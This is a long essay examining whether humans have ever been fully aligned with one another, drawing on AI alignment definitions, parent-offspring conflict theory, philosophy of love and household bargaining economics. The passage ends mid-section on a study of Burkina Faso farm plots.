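# Have humans ever been aligned with one another? The claim that no two people fully share their goals

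## What it would mean for people to be aligned

The universal misalignment claim is that no two people have ever fully shared their goals, whether they were spouses, business partners, or parent and child. Many of its recent defenders write about artificial intelligence, a field where researchers want to build systems that are "aligned" with human beings. The defenders argue that people have never been aligned with one another, so there is no shared set of human goals for a machine to be aligned with.

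Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, wrote that people are not aligned "at any level of social organization above the individual", and that aligning an AI system with humans in general will therefore be very hard. Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who called himself a relative newcomer to AI safety, thought that researchers had two easy cases in mind. One is an AI with a single user, such as the lone passenger of a self-driving car. The other is an AI that must avoid bringing catastrophe on the whole human population.

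Miller's own examples lie in between. A household robot serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. It cannot please all five all the time, so it has to work around the family's quarrels, much like a butler or a nanny. Another AI system gives tactical advice to an army platoon. It serves a lieutenant, several sergeants and their soldiers, with a few hundred enemy fighters and a few thousand civilians nearby. Miller grants that the lieutenant and the sergeants may all want to win and to avoid death, but they can differ a good deal in career plans, family situations and appetite for risk.

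Sharpe (2025), in *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, objects to the word "solving". Couples have to keep maintaining and renegotiating a marriage, so nobody expects a paper to explain how to make one permanently happy. By Sharpe's figure, about 40% of marriages end in divorce, and after twenty years a spouse may share only some of the values of the person who made the vows. Parents never finish either. A child who dutifully attends synagogue may become an atheist at college, and a well-behaved twelve-year-old may be deleting the browser history to hide what they do online. Sharpe also cites alliances between states, which break when priorities change, and economies, which no government has made immune to recession.

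One reader replied that a system good at managing and negotiating such things would itself be a solution to them. That seems fair, and it also shows that these comparisons are mostly about upkeep. A couple could renegotiate every year and still want the same things. Sharpe argues separately that "we" is not a single entity with one set of wishes, but Miller's cases, in which people want different things at the same moment, bear most directly on whether people share goals.

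Academic papers have since made versions of this claim. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that human morality is plural and varies with context and history, so the idea of a universally moral AI is ill-defined. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) objects that alignment presupposes a stable, identifiable set of human intentions or values, when these differ between groups, conflict with one another and change over time.

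### What AI researchers mean by alignment

AI alignment is the project of making AI systems pursue what some person, group or set of principles calls for. Definitions differ on who or what the AI should follow. Großmann uses a common, broad definition, which says that AI systems should act in accordance with human intentions or values. Christiano (2018) gives a much narrower one in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, where an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

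This definition is about motive. Christiano's model is a human assistant doing their best. If the assistant buys apples because they believe H likes apples, and H actually prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job, but not more aligned. Christiano had earlier used "the alignment problem" for the larger task of building AI that shares human preferences and values. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called the narrower idea "intent alignment".

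The universal misalignment claim hardly affects Christiano's definition when there is a single operator, since H need not agree with anyone else. It also has little bearing on some other goals called alignment. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, starts from avoiding an AI takeover "flagrantly contrary to the intentions and interests of human designers/users", and people can all want that while agreeing on little else. *The problem with the word alignment* distinguishes several problems that share the label. One is making an AI's processing intelligible to people, which needs no consensus about values. Another is getting an AI to learn "a human utility function", a single scale of how good each outcome is. The claim does matter there, because someone has to choose whose scale the AI learns.

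LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. On this framing, alignment comes in degrees and is always relative to someone. Both points also apply to people.

### Two kings who wanted the same thing

Alignment between people, as the term is used from here on, is the degree to which they want the same outcomes, or outcomes that can all be had together. Ordinary talk runs together at least three things:

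- Same outcome. Two people want the same state of the world to come about.
- Compatible goals. They want different things, and both can have what they want.
- Goodwill. Each is disposed to act for the other's good.

Two people can want the same thing and still have conflicting goals, as an example in Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) shows. Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V fought several wars in the 16th century, largely over the duchy of Milan. Kant repeats a pledge attributed to Francis: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Each wanted Milan for himself. Kant was arguing against the idea that the desire for happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everybody has it. Everybody desires their own happiness, he replies, and if they all made that desire their law, the result would be the extreme opposite of harmony.

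The kings agree only in their choice of words, since each wants to rule Milan himself and only one of them can. Small changes to the story give each kind of alignment without the others. If Francis had wanted Charles to have Milan, perhaps because he expected it to ruin Charles, the two would have wanted the same outcome without any goodwill on Francis's part. If Charles had cared only about Naples and Francis only about Milan, their goals would have been compatible, though neither cared what the other got. And if each king had insisted out of goodwill that the other take Milan, they would still have been in conflict.

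Aristotle made much the same point some two thousand years earlier, in Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He writes that people are of one mind only when they want the same thing "in the same hands". The two brothers in Euripides' play *Phoenissae* are not of one mind, because each wants the throne of Thebes for himself. A city is of one mind when all the citizens want Pittacus, who governed Mytilene on Lesbos, to rule and he is willing. Aristotle also limits the idea to practical matters of some consequence, so two people are not of one mind just because they hold the same views about the stars.

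Modern philosophers have a vocabulary for what goes wrong between the captains and between the kings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces it to Thomas Nagel, who drew the distinction in 1970, and Derek Parfit, who later supplied the names "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral". Suppose someone has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. Two different principles could lie behind it, where *p* is any person and *A* any action or event:

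- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Under the principle about "someone", the reason is agent-neutral. The friendship is incidental, and calling a stranger would do as well if it gave as much happiness. Under the principle about "*p*'s friend", the reason is agent-relative because the condition refers back to the person who has the reason. Parfit distinguished agent-neutral theories, which give everyone common aims, from agent-relative theories, which give different people different aims.

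Goals can also be agent-neutral or agent-relative. "That fewer people die of malaria" is agent-neutral, since anyone can state it without saying whose goal it is. "That I survive", "that my child does well" and "that I hold Milan" are agent-relative. A person who adopts someone else's agent-relative goal word for word, such as "that I hold Milan", becomes their rival.

AI researchers face a version of this problem when they design a robot that learns what people want by watching them. If the robot sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should try to get them coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore gives the robot the fixed objective of getting the human what the human wants. It models the two as players in a game with one payoff function, which the human knows and the robot has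 to discover. Because they share a payoff function, the players rank every outcome alike, so they are fully aligned by construction. A robot's designers can stipulate this shared payoff, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that economists who study employers and employees cannot, because people already have desires of their own.

The distinction also complicates Miller's platoon example. He names two interests that the platoon's leaders may share, victory and avoiding death. Victory is a single outcome that all of them can want. But if "avoid death" means that each man wants to stay alive himself, he can serve that goal by letting somebody else go through the door first. The men then share that interest only in the way the two kings shared a desire for Milan.

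Agent-relative goals need not conflict, though. A mother and father who each want "that my child does well" may be thinking of the same child. Two patients who each want treatment are in conflict only when the hospital can't treat both. Agent-neutral goals can also conflict, as when one person wants a valley to stay wild and another wants a dam there to supply a city, even though neither would benefit personally.

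### How strong a claim?

The claim that people have never been aligned has three versions, which differ greatly in strength. The strict version is that no two people ever rank all outcomes alike. The substantial version is that every relationship contains conflicts that matter. The local version is that people cannot share a goal even for a single task.

The strict version of the universal misalignment claim is the literal one, and it is almost certainly true. Ten outcomes can be ranked in 3,628,800 different orders, and two fully aligned people would have to rank them identically, along with every other possible set of outcomes. If they differ on a single pair, they are not fully aligned. Any agent-relative goal will make them differ once there is something that only one of them can have. Miller seems to have this standard in mind when he tells a reader that full AI alignment with humanity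 would require humanity to become a "global super-organism with no internal conflicts".

The strict version is uninformative because it counts a couple happily married for forty years as unaligned, just as it does the opponents in the wars over Milan. It probably counts a single person as unaligned too. Kant remarks that different inclinations prevail within one person at different times, and *The self-unalignment problem* treats a human being as a set of parts whose preferences some inner process has to combine. Miller applies the standard only between people, but there is no obvious reason to stop there when the standard is so strict. People also don't seem to need full alignment in practice. Another of Miller's readers observed that it is no problem if the United States government's values differ somewhat from a person's own, but it would be a problem if that government decided to kill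 that person.

The local version is the boldest, and a single clear case of several people wanting the same outcome, in the same hands, for as long as the job takes would refute it. Aristotle's city and a platoon that wants to hold a bridge both look like such cases. People can want the same outcome for different reasons, so it would not be enough for a defender to say that one soldier wants the bridge for a promotion and another to get home sooner. The defender would have to show that the soldiers' preferences conflict within the task itself, for instance that each would rather lose the bridge than take the most exposed post. That depends on how the soldiers behave, and the answer surely differs from platoon to platoon. Miller does not hold the local version himself. He describes the interests within a group as partly overlapping and partly conflicting.

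His examples support the substantial version, which is the one worth testing. That version has to specify which conflicts matter, because otherwise every disagreement about dinner would count and the claim would become the strict version again. A workable rule is that a conflict matters when it would change what one party does, leading them to pay, bargain, hide something or leave.

One of Miller's readers argued that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, and that whether to save a person dying of cancer has a straightforward answer. Miller replied that a great many people think mortality is natural and good, and he told another reader that plenty of groups even advocate human extinction. He did accept that most people in most cultures think murder is worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. This is considerable agreement,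 but a thief can accept the whole ranking and still steal. Miller's reply about death is good evidence against unanimity among billions of strangers, but it doesn't show that serious conflict reaches into every friendship and family, as the substantial version of the claim requires.

A kind of relationship would count as evidence against the substantial version if the people in it had a lot at stake and plenty of chances to gain at each other's expense, yet regularly chose what the other would have chosen for them both. One such kind would refute "every". A few unusual couples would weaken the claim less, since "nearly every" is strong enough for most of what Miller wants to argue. The search should begin with the people who have the most reason to want the same things, because conflict between strangers is unsurprising. A lack of quarrels isn't enough to show alignment, since a household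 may be peaceful only because somebody has stopped asking for what they want.

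## Parents and children: why close kin want different things

Parents and children are the obvious place to start looking for two people who fully share their goals. Most parents want their children to do well and would give up a great deal for them. Evolutionary biologists still expect conflict between parent and child.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Relatedness, or *r*, is the chance that a gene in one individual has a copy in another through recent shared descent. It is 1/2 between parent and child, 1/2 on average between full siblings, 1/4 between half siblings and 1 between identical twins.

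In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton used *r* to explain how self-sacrifice could evolve. Suppose a gene makes its bearer help a relative. The bearer loses *c* and the relative gains *b*, both counted in surviving offspring. The relative carries the same gene with probability *r*, so the gene becomes more common if *rb* > *c*, which is known as Hamilton's rule. A gene that makes someone give up one child to help a full sibling will spread only if the sibling has more than two extra children as a result.

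Biologists often say that a gene "gains" from something or has an "interest" in it. Genes have no wishes, so biologists mean only that the thing makes copies of the gene more common.

### Trivers on parents and offspring

Robert Trivers applied this reasoning to families in 1974. He defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one child that improves that child's chances of survival and leaves the parent less able to invest in others. Suppose another month of breastfeeding benefits one child by *B* and harms the mother's other children by *C*.

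- A gene in the mother has a 1/2 chance of being in each of her children. It gains *B*/2 through this child and loses *C*/2 through the others, so it spreads if *B* > *C*.
- A gene in the child is certain to be in that child and has a chance *r* of being in a sibling. It spreads if *B* > *rC*.

Suppose this child's full siblings lose 4 units from the extra month. If the child gains 6, genes in both mother and child gain, and if the child gains only 1, both lose. If the child gains 3, the child's gene gains because 3 is more than half of 4, but the mother's gene loses because 3 is less than 4. Conflict therefore exists only when *B*/*C*, the child's gain divided by the siblings' loss, lies between *r* (here one half) and 1.

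The same reasoning gives the amount of investment that is best for each party. Suppose an investment of *x* has benefit *B*(*x*) = 10√*x* and cost *C*(*x*) = *x*. The benefit has diminishing returns, since the first 25 units bring the child 50 and the next 75 bring only another 50. *Microchimerism as a source of information on future pregnancies* (Úbeda and Wild, 2023) gives the quantity that selection maximises as *b*(*x*) − *c*(*x*) for the mother and *b*(*x*) − *r*·*c*(*x*) for the child. With the functions above, the mother's expression peaks where 5/√*x* = 1, at *x* = 25. The child's peaks where 5/√*x* = *r*, at *x* = 100 with full siblings and *x* = 400 with half siblings.

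| Whose optimum | Investment *x* | Benefit to this child | Cost to siblings | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Child with full siblings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Child with half siblings | 400 | 200 | 400 | −200 |

Up to 25 units, each extra unit benefits the genes of both mother and child. Between 25 and 100, each extra unit benefits the genes of a child with full siblings but harms the mother's, and beyond 100 it harms both. The mother's optimum stays at 25 whoever the fathers are, because she is equally related to all her children.

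The gap is this wide only because the example uses a square root. If the benefit rose in a straight line, each party would do best with either everything or nothing, and they would disagree only if the slope were between *r* and 1.

The conflict should also vary with the mother's circumstances. In *Mother Nature*, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued that human mothers face unusual conflicts of interest with their offspring. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* attributes these conflicts to human mothers often having several dependent children at once, while other great apes support one infant until it can feed itself. Age should matter too, since a woman near menopause has few future children who could lose out if she gives more to the current one. In *Opposite differential risks for autism and schizophrenia based on maternal age*, Byars and Boomsma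 (2016) used this idea to interpret records of 1.7 million Danish births. Autism was more common among children of older parents, and many schizophrenia-related disorders were more common among children of younger mothers. Byars and Boomsma suggest that women's bodies restrain the fetus's demands more when the women are younger, but they did not test this directly.

### Conflict inside one child

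Trivers's *r* is an average over the genes a child got from its mother and those it got from its father. The evolutionary biologist David Haig gave each set its own value, as *Troubled sleep* (Haig 2014) explains. A gene from the mother has a 1/2 chance of being in her next child. A gene from the father has the same chance if he also fathers the next child, and no chance if another man does. If half of her later children have a different father, the average chance for paternal genes is 1/4. With the curves above, the best level of investment is then 100 for the child's maternal genes and 400 for its paternal genes.

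Most genes work the same way whichever parent they came from, so selection can only favor the effect that works best on average across the two cases. But about 120 human genes are "imprinted", meaning that a child's cells use the copy from one parent and silence the copy from the other. Such genes can evolve to have opposing effects within one body. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* models this as a tug-of-war in which each escalation may bring the shared body closer to intolerable damage.

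If a woman has all her children with one man, the two figures are equal and the conflict inside the child disappears, but the conflict between mother and child remains.

### Babies who wake at night

Haig applies the theory to babies waking at night. Frequent suckling, especially at night, delays the return of a mother's fertility, and Nicholas Blurton Jones and a colleague had proposed that night waking is an adaptation that delays the birth of a rival sibling. Where food is scarce and infections are common, a new sibling could seriously threaten the older child's survival. In rural Senegal, 16% of children died in their second year if a sibling was born in that year, compared with 4% otherwise. These data are observational, and some of the causation may run the other way, since a mother whose sick baby stops nursing may conceive sooner.

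Other facts fit as well. Infants' sleep becomes more broken after about six months, when many mothers would become fertile again. Breastfed babies wake more than bottle-fed ones, even in Thailand, where babies usually sleep with their parents.

Haig's most distinctive evidence comes from two rare disorders involving the same cluster of imprinted genes. Babies with Prader-Willi syndrome, who lack the father's copy, suck feebly and sleep a lot. Babies with Angelman syndrome, who lack the mother's copy, wake often. We would expect this pattern if paternal genes promote waking and maternal genes promote sleep. However, both disorders have many other symptoms, so the sleep pattern could be a side effect.

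### Pregnancy

Haig argued in 1993 that conflict between mother and fetus could explain some oddities of pregnancy. For instance, the placenta releases large amounts of growth-promoting hormones into the mother's blood, but they have very little effect on her.

Furness (2025), in *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth*, looked for signs of conflict in about 3.55 million single births in the United States in 2022. The babies weighed 3,272 grams on average, but newborn deaths were rarest between 3,500 and 3,700 grams. Average gestation was 38.45 weeks, but deaths were rarest at 39 to 40 weeks. Both gaps are in the direction the theory predicts, since a mother's body should stop investing before the point that is best for the current baby.

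The evidence is better on weight than on timing. Very early births lower the average length of gestation, but the median was 39 weeks, which is already within the safest range. The median weight was 3,300 grams, well below the safest range for weight. However, a gap of 200 grams could have causes other than conflict, such as the size of the mother's pelvis or the limits of her metabolism. Furness thinks conflict is compatible with both explanations, and expects it to matter only for a short period late in pregnancy.

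The evidence from imprinting disorders is mixed. As the theory predicts, overactive paternal genes tend to produce an oversized fetus, and overactive maternal genes an undersized one. But both kinds of disorder are linked to early birth, although one might expect overactive paternal genes to prolong pregnancy. Among babies with Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome, which involves overactive paternal genes, 39% are born early, as are 41% of those with its maternal counterpart, Silver-Russell syndrome. The rate for all single births was 8.7%. Furness suggests that an overgrown fetus has to come out early for safety. That may well be true, but if the theory can explain early birth in both disorders, early birth in either is only weak evidence for it.

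Stadtmauer, Basanta and colleagues (2025), in *Cell type and cell signalling innovations underlying mammalian pregnancy*, tested for an arms race between mother and fetus across six species, from opossums to humans. Such a race should make the mother's receptors for a fetal signal scarcer as that signal grows stronger over evolutionary time. They found no general trend. The clearest exception was the growth factor IGF2, but with so few species, even that result was statistically marginal at best.

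Evidence on pregnancy sickness also contradicts one version of the theory, which predicted more nausea in mothers whose embryos were less viable. *Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness* reports no such association.

### Earwigs, beetles and rats

*Parent–offspring conflict and the genetic trade-offs shaping parental investment* (Kölliker, Boos and colleagues, 2015) reports a breeding experiment on earwigs of a kind that nobody can run on human families. Earwig mothers guard their eggs, feed their young and have at most two clutches. For six generations, the researchers bred some lines from females with relatively large second clutches and others from females with small second clutches or none. The experiment included 2,720 females and their offspring.

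Lines with small second clutches evolved healthier first clutches, as expected if investment in the first clutch comes at the expense of the second. More of their eggs hatched, the embryos developed faster, and the young survived better and gained more weight. Mothers in the other lines became increasingly likely to eat their own eggs.

Whether a trade-off leads to conflict depends partly on the shape of its curve. Kölliker and colleagues found diminishing returns at the egg stage, so mother and offspring had different optima there. After hatching, the trade-off was roughly linear and the evidence for conflict was weak. This surprised them because theories of family conflict usually focus on begging and feeding, which happen after hatching. They concluded that conflict is "not inevitable".

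Sahm, Prang and Steiger (2022), in *Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni-and biparental care*, asked whether the outcome of this conflict is closer to the parents' optimum or the offspring's. They studied burying beetles, which raise their larvae on a dead mouse or similar carcass. They gave mothers between zero and ten larvae and followed 544 broods. A mother with few larvae can lay again, and those who did raised more offspring in total. They often closed the feeding hole in the carcass as well, and in 37 cases the whole first brood died. Yet many mothers kept caring for a small brood when they would have done better to lay again, so the outcome was closer to the larvae's optimum. Mothers with a male partner laid again more often, which moved the outcome towards the parents' optimum.

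Weaning is supposed to be the clearest case of conflict between mother and offspring in mammals. Cox and Hager (2016), in *Mothers Do Not Show Increased Offspring Avoidance and Elevated Corticosterone Levels*, expected rat mothers to find it stressful. They housed ten mothers in ordinary cages and ten in cages with an upper level that the pups could rarely reach, and measured traces of the stress hormone corticosterone in the mothers' droppings. In both kinds of cage, hormone levels were lower during weaning than before it. Mothers did not retreat to the upper level more when their pups pestered them more.

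The study was small, and it did find one sign of friction. Mothers nursed less when their pups begged more, though the pups may have begged more because they were hungry. Cox and Hager cite the biologist Patrick Bateson's point that evolutionary conflict need not produce conflict in behaviour. Selection may already have resolved the conflict. Godfray complained in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict* (1995) that nobody knew how the genetic conflict would affect behaviour, and the rat results suggest that this is still a problem. If the theory is compatible with both squabbling and peace, then squabbling in families is poor evidence for it.

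### Having a stake in someone else

Other forces also bring individuals' interests together, even when they are unrelated. Biologists call the degree to which organisms affect one another's success in passing on their genes, for better or worse, fitness interdependence. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes a stake index, *s*, which measures how closely changes in one individual's fitness track changes in another's. Helping is advantageous when *sb* > *c*. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cooperating to show that you care* that this is Hamilton's rule with *r* replaced by the broader *s*. A stake can come from shared genes, but also from shared children, a long partnership, or safety in numbers. It can be negative, as when a rival would benefit from someone's death.

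Barclay and colleagues give the example of Martu women in Australia's Western Desert, who hunt small animals and share the meat so widely that the best hunters may keep only a small part of their catch. The hunters also depend on one another in other ways, such as for reliable childcare while they hunt.

A stake shrinks when the partner is easy to replace, and Barclay (2025) calculates by how much in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*. Suppose two partners each gain 2 units from every round of cooperation and expect ten more rounds, worth 20 units to each. One is in danger, and secret help would raise their chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The other should give up to 2 units to provide it. If there is a 75% chance of finding an equally good replacement, the help is worth only half a unit.

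A couple's reproductive interests coincide completely if neither partner will ever have a child with anyone else, even if widowed, and neither has other relatives to favour. Every child of one is then a child of the other, so whatever adds to one partner's reproductive success adds equally to the other's, and the stake index is 1. Their interests still differ from their children's. In the earlier example, both parents do best at 25 units and each child does best at 100.

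Few human couples, if any, meet these conditions. Widows and widowers remarry, and most people have brothers, sisters, nieces or nephews who are not related to their spouse. Even a couple who met the conditions could disagree about religion or how to spend their money.

### From genes to goals

This last point applies to the whole theory. The universal misalignment claim is about people's goals, and a conflict between the interests of genes does not by itself show that those goals conflict.

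A fetus has no goals, so the evidence from pregnancy, including the largest human dataset here, cannot show that a mother and her child want different things. Night waking is better evidence, because the baby wants to be fed, the mother wants to sleep, and the conflict makes her get up. But the baby has no wish to delay a sibling, and Haig says that the hypothesis implies no conscious motive in either of them. A mother who uses contraception and plans no more children still has to get up, so her conflict with her baby is about sleep, even if evolution explains why babies wake.

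People's goals can also differ greatly from what would best spread their genes. Haig quotes a World Fertility Survey report, which observed that a family that wanted as many surviving children as possible would keep having babies as fast as it could, despite the many extra deaths. The report said this was hard to recommend because of the "disastrous human consequences". Most parents would surely agree, putting the good of the children they have ahead of spreading their genes. Adoptive parents often do the same for a child with whom they share no recent ancestry.

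A parent may sincerely want only the child's good. Parental love is not a disguised wish to spread genes, just as hunger is not a disguised wish for calories. Such a parent can still disagree with the child, for example over whether a sixteen-year-old should leave school, but they disagree about what is good for the child, and relatedness is not the cause. Trivers's kind of conflict needs a second child. A father who wants both of his daughters to do well has to divide his time and money between them, and each daughter may want more than half.

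To connect the genes with the goals, researchers would have to measure what family members want. One measure is the welfare trade-off ratio, which Barclay and colleagues describe as the value someone places on another person's welfare relative to their own. A person with a ratio of 0.5 towards a sister will help her when she gains more than twice what they lose. Studies have found that the ratio predicts how willing people are to cooperate, but Barclay and colleagues expect it to track the real stake only imperfectly. *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans* notes that people cannot know their real stake for certain. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that people who believe they share a fate with someone are more likely to help when that person is in need. This is evidence about the effects of the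 belief, which may be wrong.

A direct test would ask parents and children separately how the parent should divide something valuable, then have each make a real choice, preferably in private. If Trivers's theory applies to goals, children should want a larger share for themselves than their parents want to give them, and this gap should be wider when the children are half siblings than when they are full siblings. Researchers would have to allow for other differences, since half siblings are more likely to have lived through a divorce and may have spent less time in the same home. *Commonly observed sex differences in direct aggression are absent or reversed*, a study of aggression between siblings, found results consistent with an evolutionary explanation but could not establish the mechanism. It recommends comparing twins, full siblings, half siblings and unrelated siblings.

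Twins would be especially useful because they are the same age and usually grow up together. For identical twins *r* is 1, so the child's condition, *B* > *rC*, becomes the same as the mother's. When only the two of them are competing, an identical twin should want the same division as the mother, and a fraternal twin should want a larger share than she wants to give it. If identical twins fought over their shares as hard as fraternal twins do, relatedness would explain very little of what children want from their parents.

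## Couples: shared lives and separate aims

Most people in modern societies choose their partners, so they can look for someone who wants the same things. Some philosophers go further and hold that love turns two sets of interests into one.

### Lovers as a "we"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) groups Roger Scruton, Mark Fisher and Robert Solomon as defenders of the union view. Scruton made the boldest claim, writing in 1986 that love exists once "all distinction between my interests and your interests is overcome". Fisher claimed that the lovers' concerns, feelings and actions fuse only partially. Solomon thought that lovers redefine who they are through the relationship until they share an identity.

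Robert Nozick thinks lovers need only want to form a "we" with each other and want the other to want it too. Partners in a "we" pool their well-being, so that what is bad for one is bad for both. They also pool some of their autonomy by giving up the right to make certain decisions alone. Nozick imagines someone who leaves an interesting article for their partner, who would find it even more interesting, because it is enough for the "we" that one of them reads it.

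Scruton's lovers would be fully aligned, but Nozick's would not. Nozick's lovers pool their decisions, and two people who already ranked every option the same way would have no reason to do that, since either could decide for both. The couple with the article have different tastes, but they share the aim that whoever would enjoy it more should read it, so both can want the same person to have it.

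Alan Soble objects that a complete union would make self-sacrifice impossible. If a wife's interests simply are her husband's interests, he gives up nothing of his own when he moves abroad for her career. He also could not be selfish towards her, though husbands plainly can be. Jennifer Whiting adds that a lover should care about the beloved for the beloved's own sake, not as an extension of the lover. Marilyn Friedman answers the objection by giving up full alignment. She loosens the union into a federation, in which two people act together for many purposes but remain separate agents.

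Soble, Gabriele Taylor and Harry Frankfurt hold the rival "robust concern" view, that loving someone consists mainly of wanting their good as an end in itself. This requires two sets of interests, since the lover must be able to choose something they see is good for the other person but bad for themselves. In the terms used earlier, love is then a kind of goodwill, and two people can have it without wanting the same outcome. Kyla Ebels-Duggan points out that someone who aims only at their partner's well-being might block the partner's plans whenever they seem unwise. Defenders of the view reply that a person's well-being normally includes running their own life. Even so, a husband may love his wife a great deal and still disagree with her about whether she should take up motorcycling.

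Both views are about what love is, so we can't use either to work out how many couples have merged their interests. Economists have tried to find out by studying what couples do with their money.

### One decision-maker or two?

Economists long treated a household as if it were one person. In this "unitary" model, as Pollak describes it, a married couple maximises a single family utility function within a single budget. The couple therefore "pools" its income, meaning that its spending depends on its total income and not on which partner receives it.

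Pierre-André Chiappori's "collective" model gives the wife and the husband separate utility functions, *U*<sub>F</sub> and *U*<sub>M</sub>. It assumes only that they reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which neither could be made better off without making the other worse off. In the simplest version, they act as if maximising *U*<sub>F</sub> + *λU*<sub>M</sub>, where *λ* is the weight of his wishes relative to hers.

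Suppose a couple has £100 to spend on clothes, and each person's utility is the logarithm of what they spend on their own. If the couple maximises her utility plus *λ* times his, she gets 100/(1 + *λ*) pounds, which is £50 if *λ* is 1 and £40 if *λ* is 1.5. If a state benefit is paid to her instead of through his wages, and this strengthens her position, *λ* falls and her share rises, although the couple is no richer. In the unitary model, moving the benefit does not change her share.

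Whether a benefit strengthens a mother's bargaining position depends on what each partner would have if they failed to agree, which economists call the threat point. Lundberg and Pollak show that if the alternative to agreement is divorce, it makes no difference which parent receives a child allowance during the marriage, presumably because the parent who keeps the children would get it after the divorce. It can matter if the alternative is an uncooperative marriage in which each partner looks after their own affairs.

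Couples who don't cooperate can look as if they pool their income, according to *Distributional effects household models separate spheres and income pooling*. For example, two partners might each decide separately how much to pay towards the heating. If £10 of income moves from him to her, she can pay £10 more and he £10 less, and the house stays just as warm. So a couple can pass the pooling test, by spending the same whoever receives the income, and still have separate aims. Failing the test is more informative, because two people who ranked every outcome alike would have no reason to spend her money differently from his.

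### How one generous person can make everyone cooperate

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, argued that even a household with selfish members will act as one if a single member, the "head", cares enough about the others to give money to all of them.

Suppose a husband earns £800 a week and his wife £200, and he always tops up her income so that she has 40% of the total. He gives her £200, so she ends up with £400. If £100 of his income moves to her, he gives her only £100, and she still has £400. Even if she cared only about herself, she would do something that costs her £50 and earns him £150, because the family's income would rise to £1,100 and her 40% to £440.

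Becker's "rotten kid theorem" is named for the selfish child of a generous parent. He concluded that enough love in one family member leads the others, as if by an invisible hand, to behave as though they loved everyone too. He also applied the idea to manners. A husband who likes to read in bed will do so only if he values the reading more than the sleep his wife would lose, and he will then more than make it up to her. But the comparison depends on what her sleep is worth to him.

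An outsider would see a harmonious marriage in both cases. The selfish wife wants the family's income to be as large as possible, but she would like 50% of it rather than 40%. Under the theorem, the couple agrees on how much the family should earn and still disagrees on how to divide it.

Strong altruism can also cause conflict within a family. Becker notes that if every member were altruistic enough, all of them would want to give and none would want to accept.

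The theorem can also fail when people care about things other than money, as Bergstrom (1989) showed by example in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*. Suppose the wife gets more enjoyment from spending when she has more free time. If she works less than would be best for the couple, she gets more enjoyment from each extra pound, and her husband may respond by giving her more money. Bergstrom (2005) adds in *The Rotten Kid Theorem* that the theorem can fail when people choose between spending now and saving for later, and when families face yes-or-no choices such as whether to move house or have a child.

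Bergstrom worked out the general condition for the theorem to hold. Each recipient *i* must have a utility of the form *A*(*a*)*x<sub>i</sub>* + *B<sub>i</sub>*(*a*), where *x<sub>i</sub>* is that person's spending, *a* stands for everything the family members do, and *A*(*a*) is the same for all recipients. An extra pound must therefore do equal good to everyone, so that nobody can attract more of the money by changing how much they benefit from it. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) gives a somewhat weaker condition, but it places further demands on how the head weighs one person's welfare against another's. Few marriages can fit either condition exactly, and many of the decisions that matter most to couples are yes-or-no.

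### From his wallet to her purse

In the late 1970s the British government moved a substantial child allowance from fathers to mothers. In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) used a national survey of family spending and found that families began to spend more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. This should not happen if couples pool their income.

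This well-known result is weaker than it looks. The support changed from a tax reduction to cash, which might have affected spending regardless of who received it. In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Hotchkiss (2005) found that relative spending on women's clothing also rose among childless couples, who were not eligible for the benefit. She concluded that the evidence could not rule out either bargaining or pooling.

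A 2003 reform in Britain allowed a better test. Until then, the government had topped up the wages of low-paid parents, usually through the main earner's pay packet. The top-up averaged about £81 a week, and the main earner in a recipient couple made about £201. The reform split the top-up in two and sent the part for children to whichever parent mainly looked after them. *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption* (Fisher 2014) compared the spending of low-income couples before and after the change, with middle-income couples as a control group.

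Spending rose on toys, games and musical instruments and fell on gambling. The largest effects were on things the whole family uses, with more spent on the home and less on holidays. Fisher calls the effects modest, and they disappeared when he looked only at broad categories. Testing many narrow categories will also turn up a few changes by chance. Still, the control group makes this better evidence than the clothing result, and the pattern suggests that some mothers and fathers wanted to spend the same money on different things.

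The Women's Budget Group's *Distribution of Money* (2021) cites a 2010 EU study in which about 30% of couples did not fully pool their income. The rest presumably did, though couples can pool their income without agreeing on how to use it.

### Manure on the husband's field

Two people who want different things can still make the most of what they have and then bargain over the shares. In *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, Udry (1995) tested whether families in Burkina Faso do this.

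Families there farm many plots at once. The household head manages some for everyone, while the wives and other adults have their own plots and can largely use the crops as they like. Udry drew on a survey of 150 households in six villages. Between 1981 and 1983, fieldworkers visited about every ten days and recorded the work, manure and harvest on 4,655 plots.

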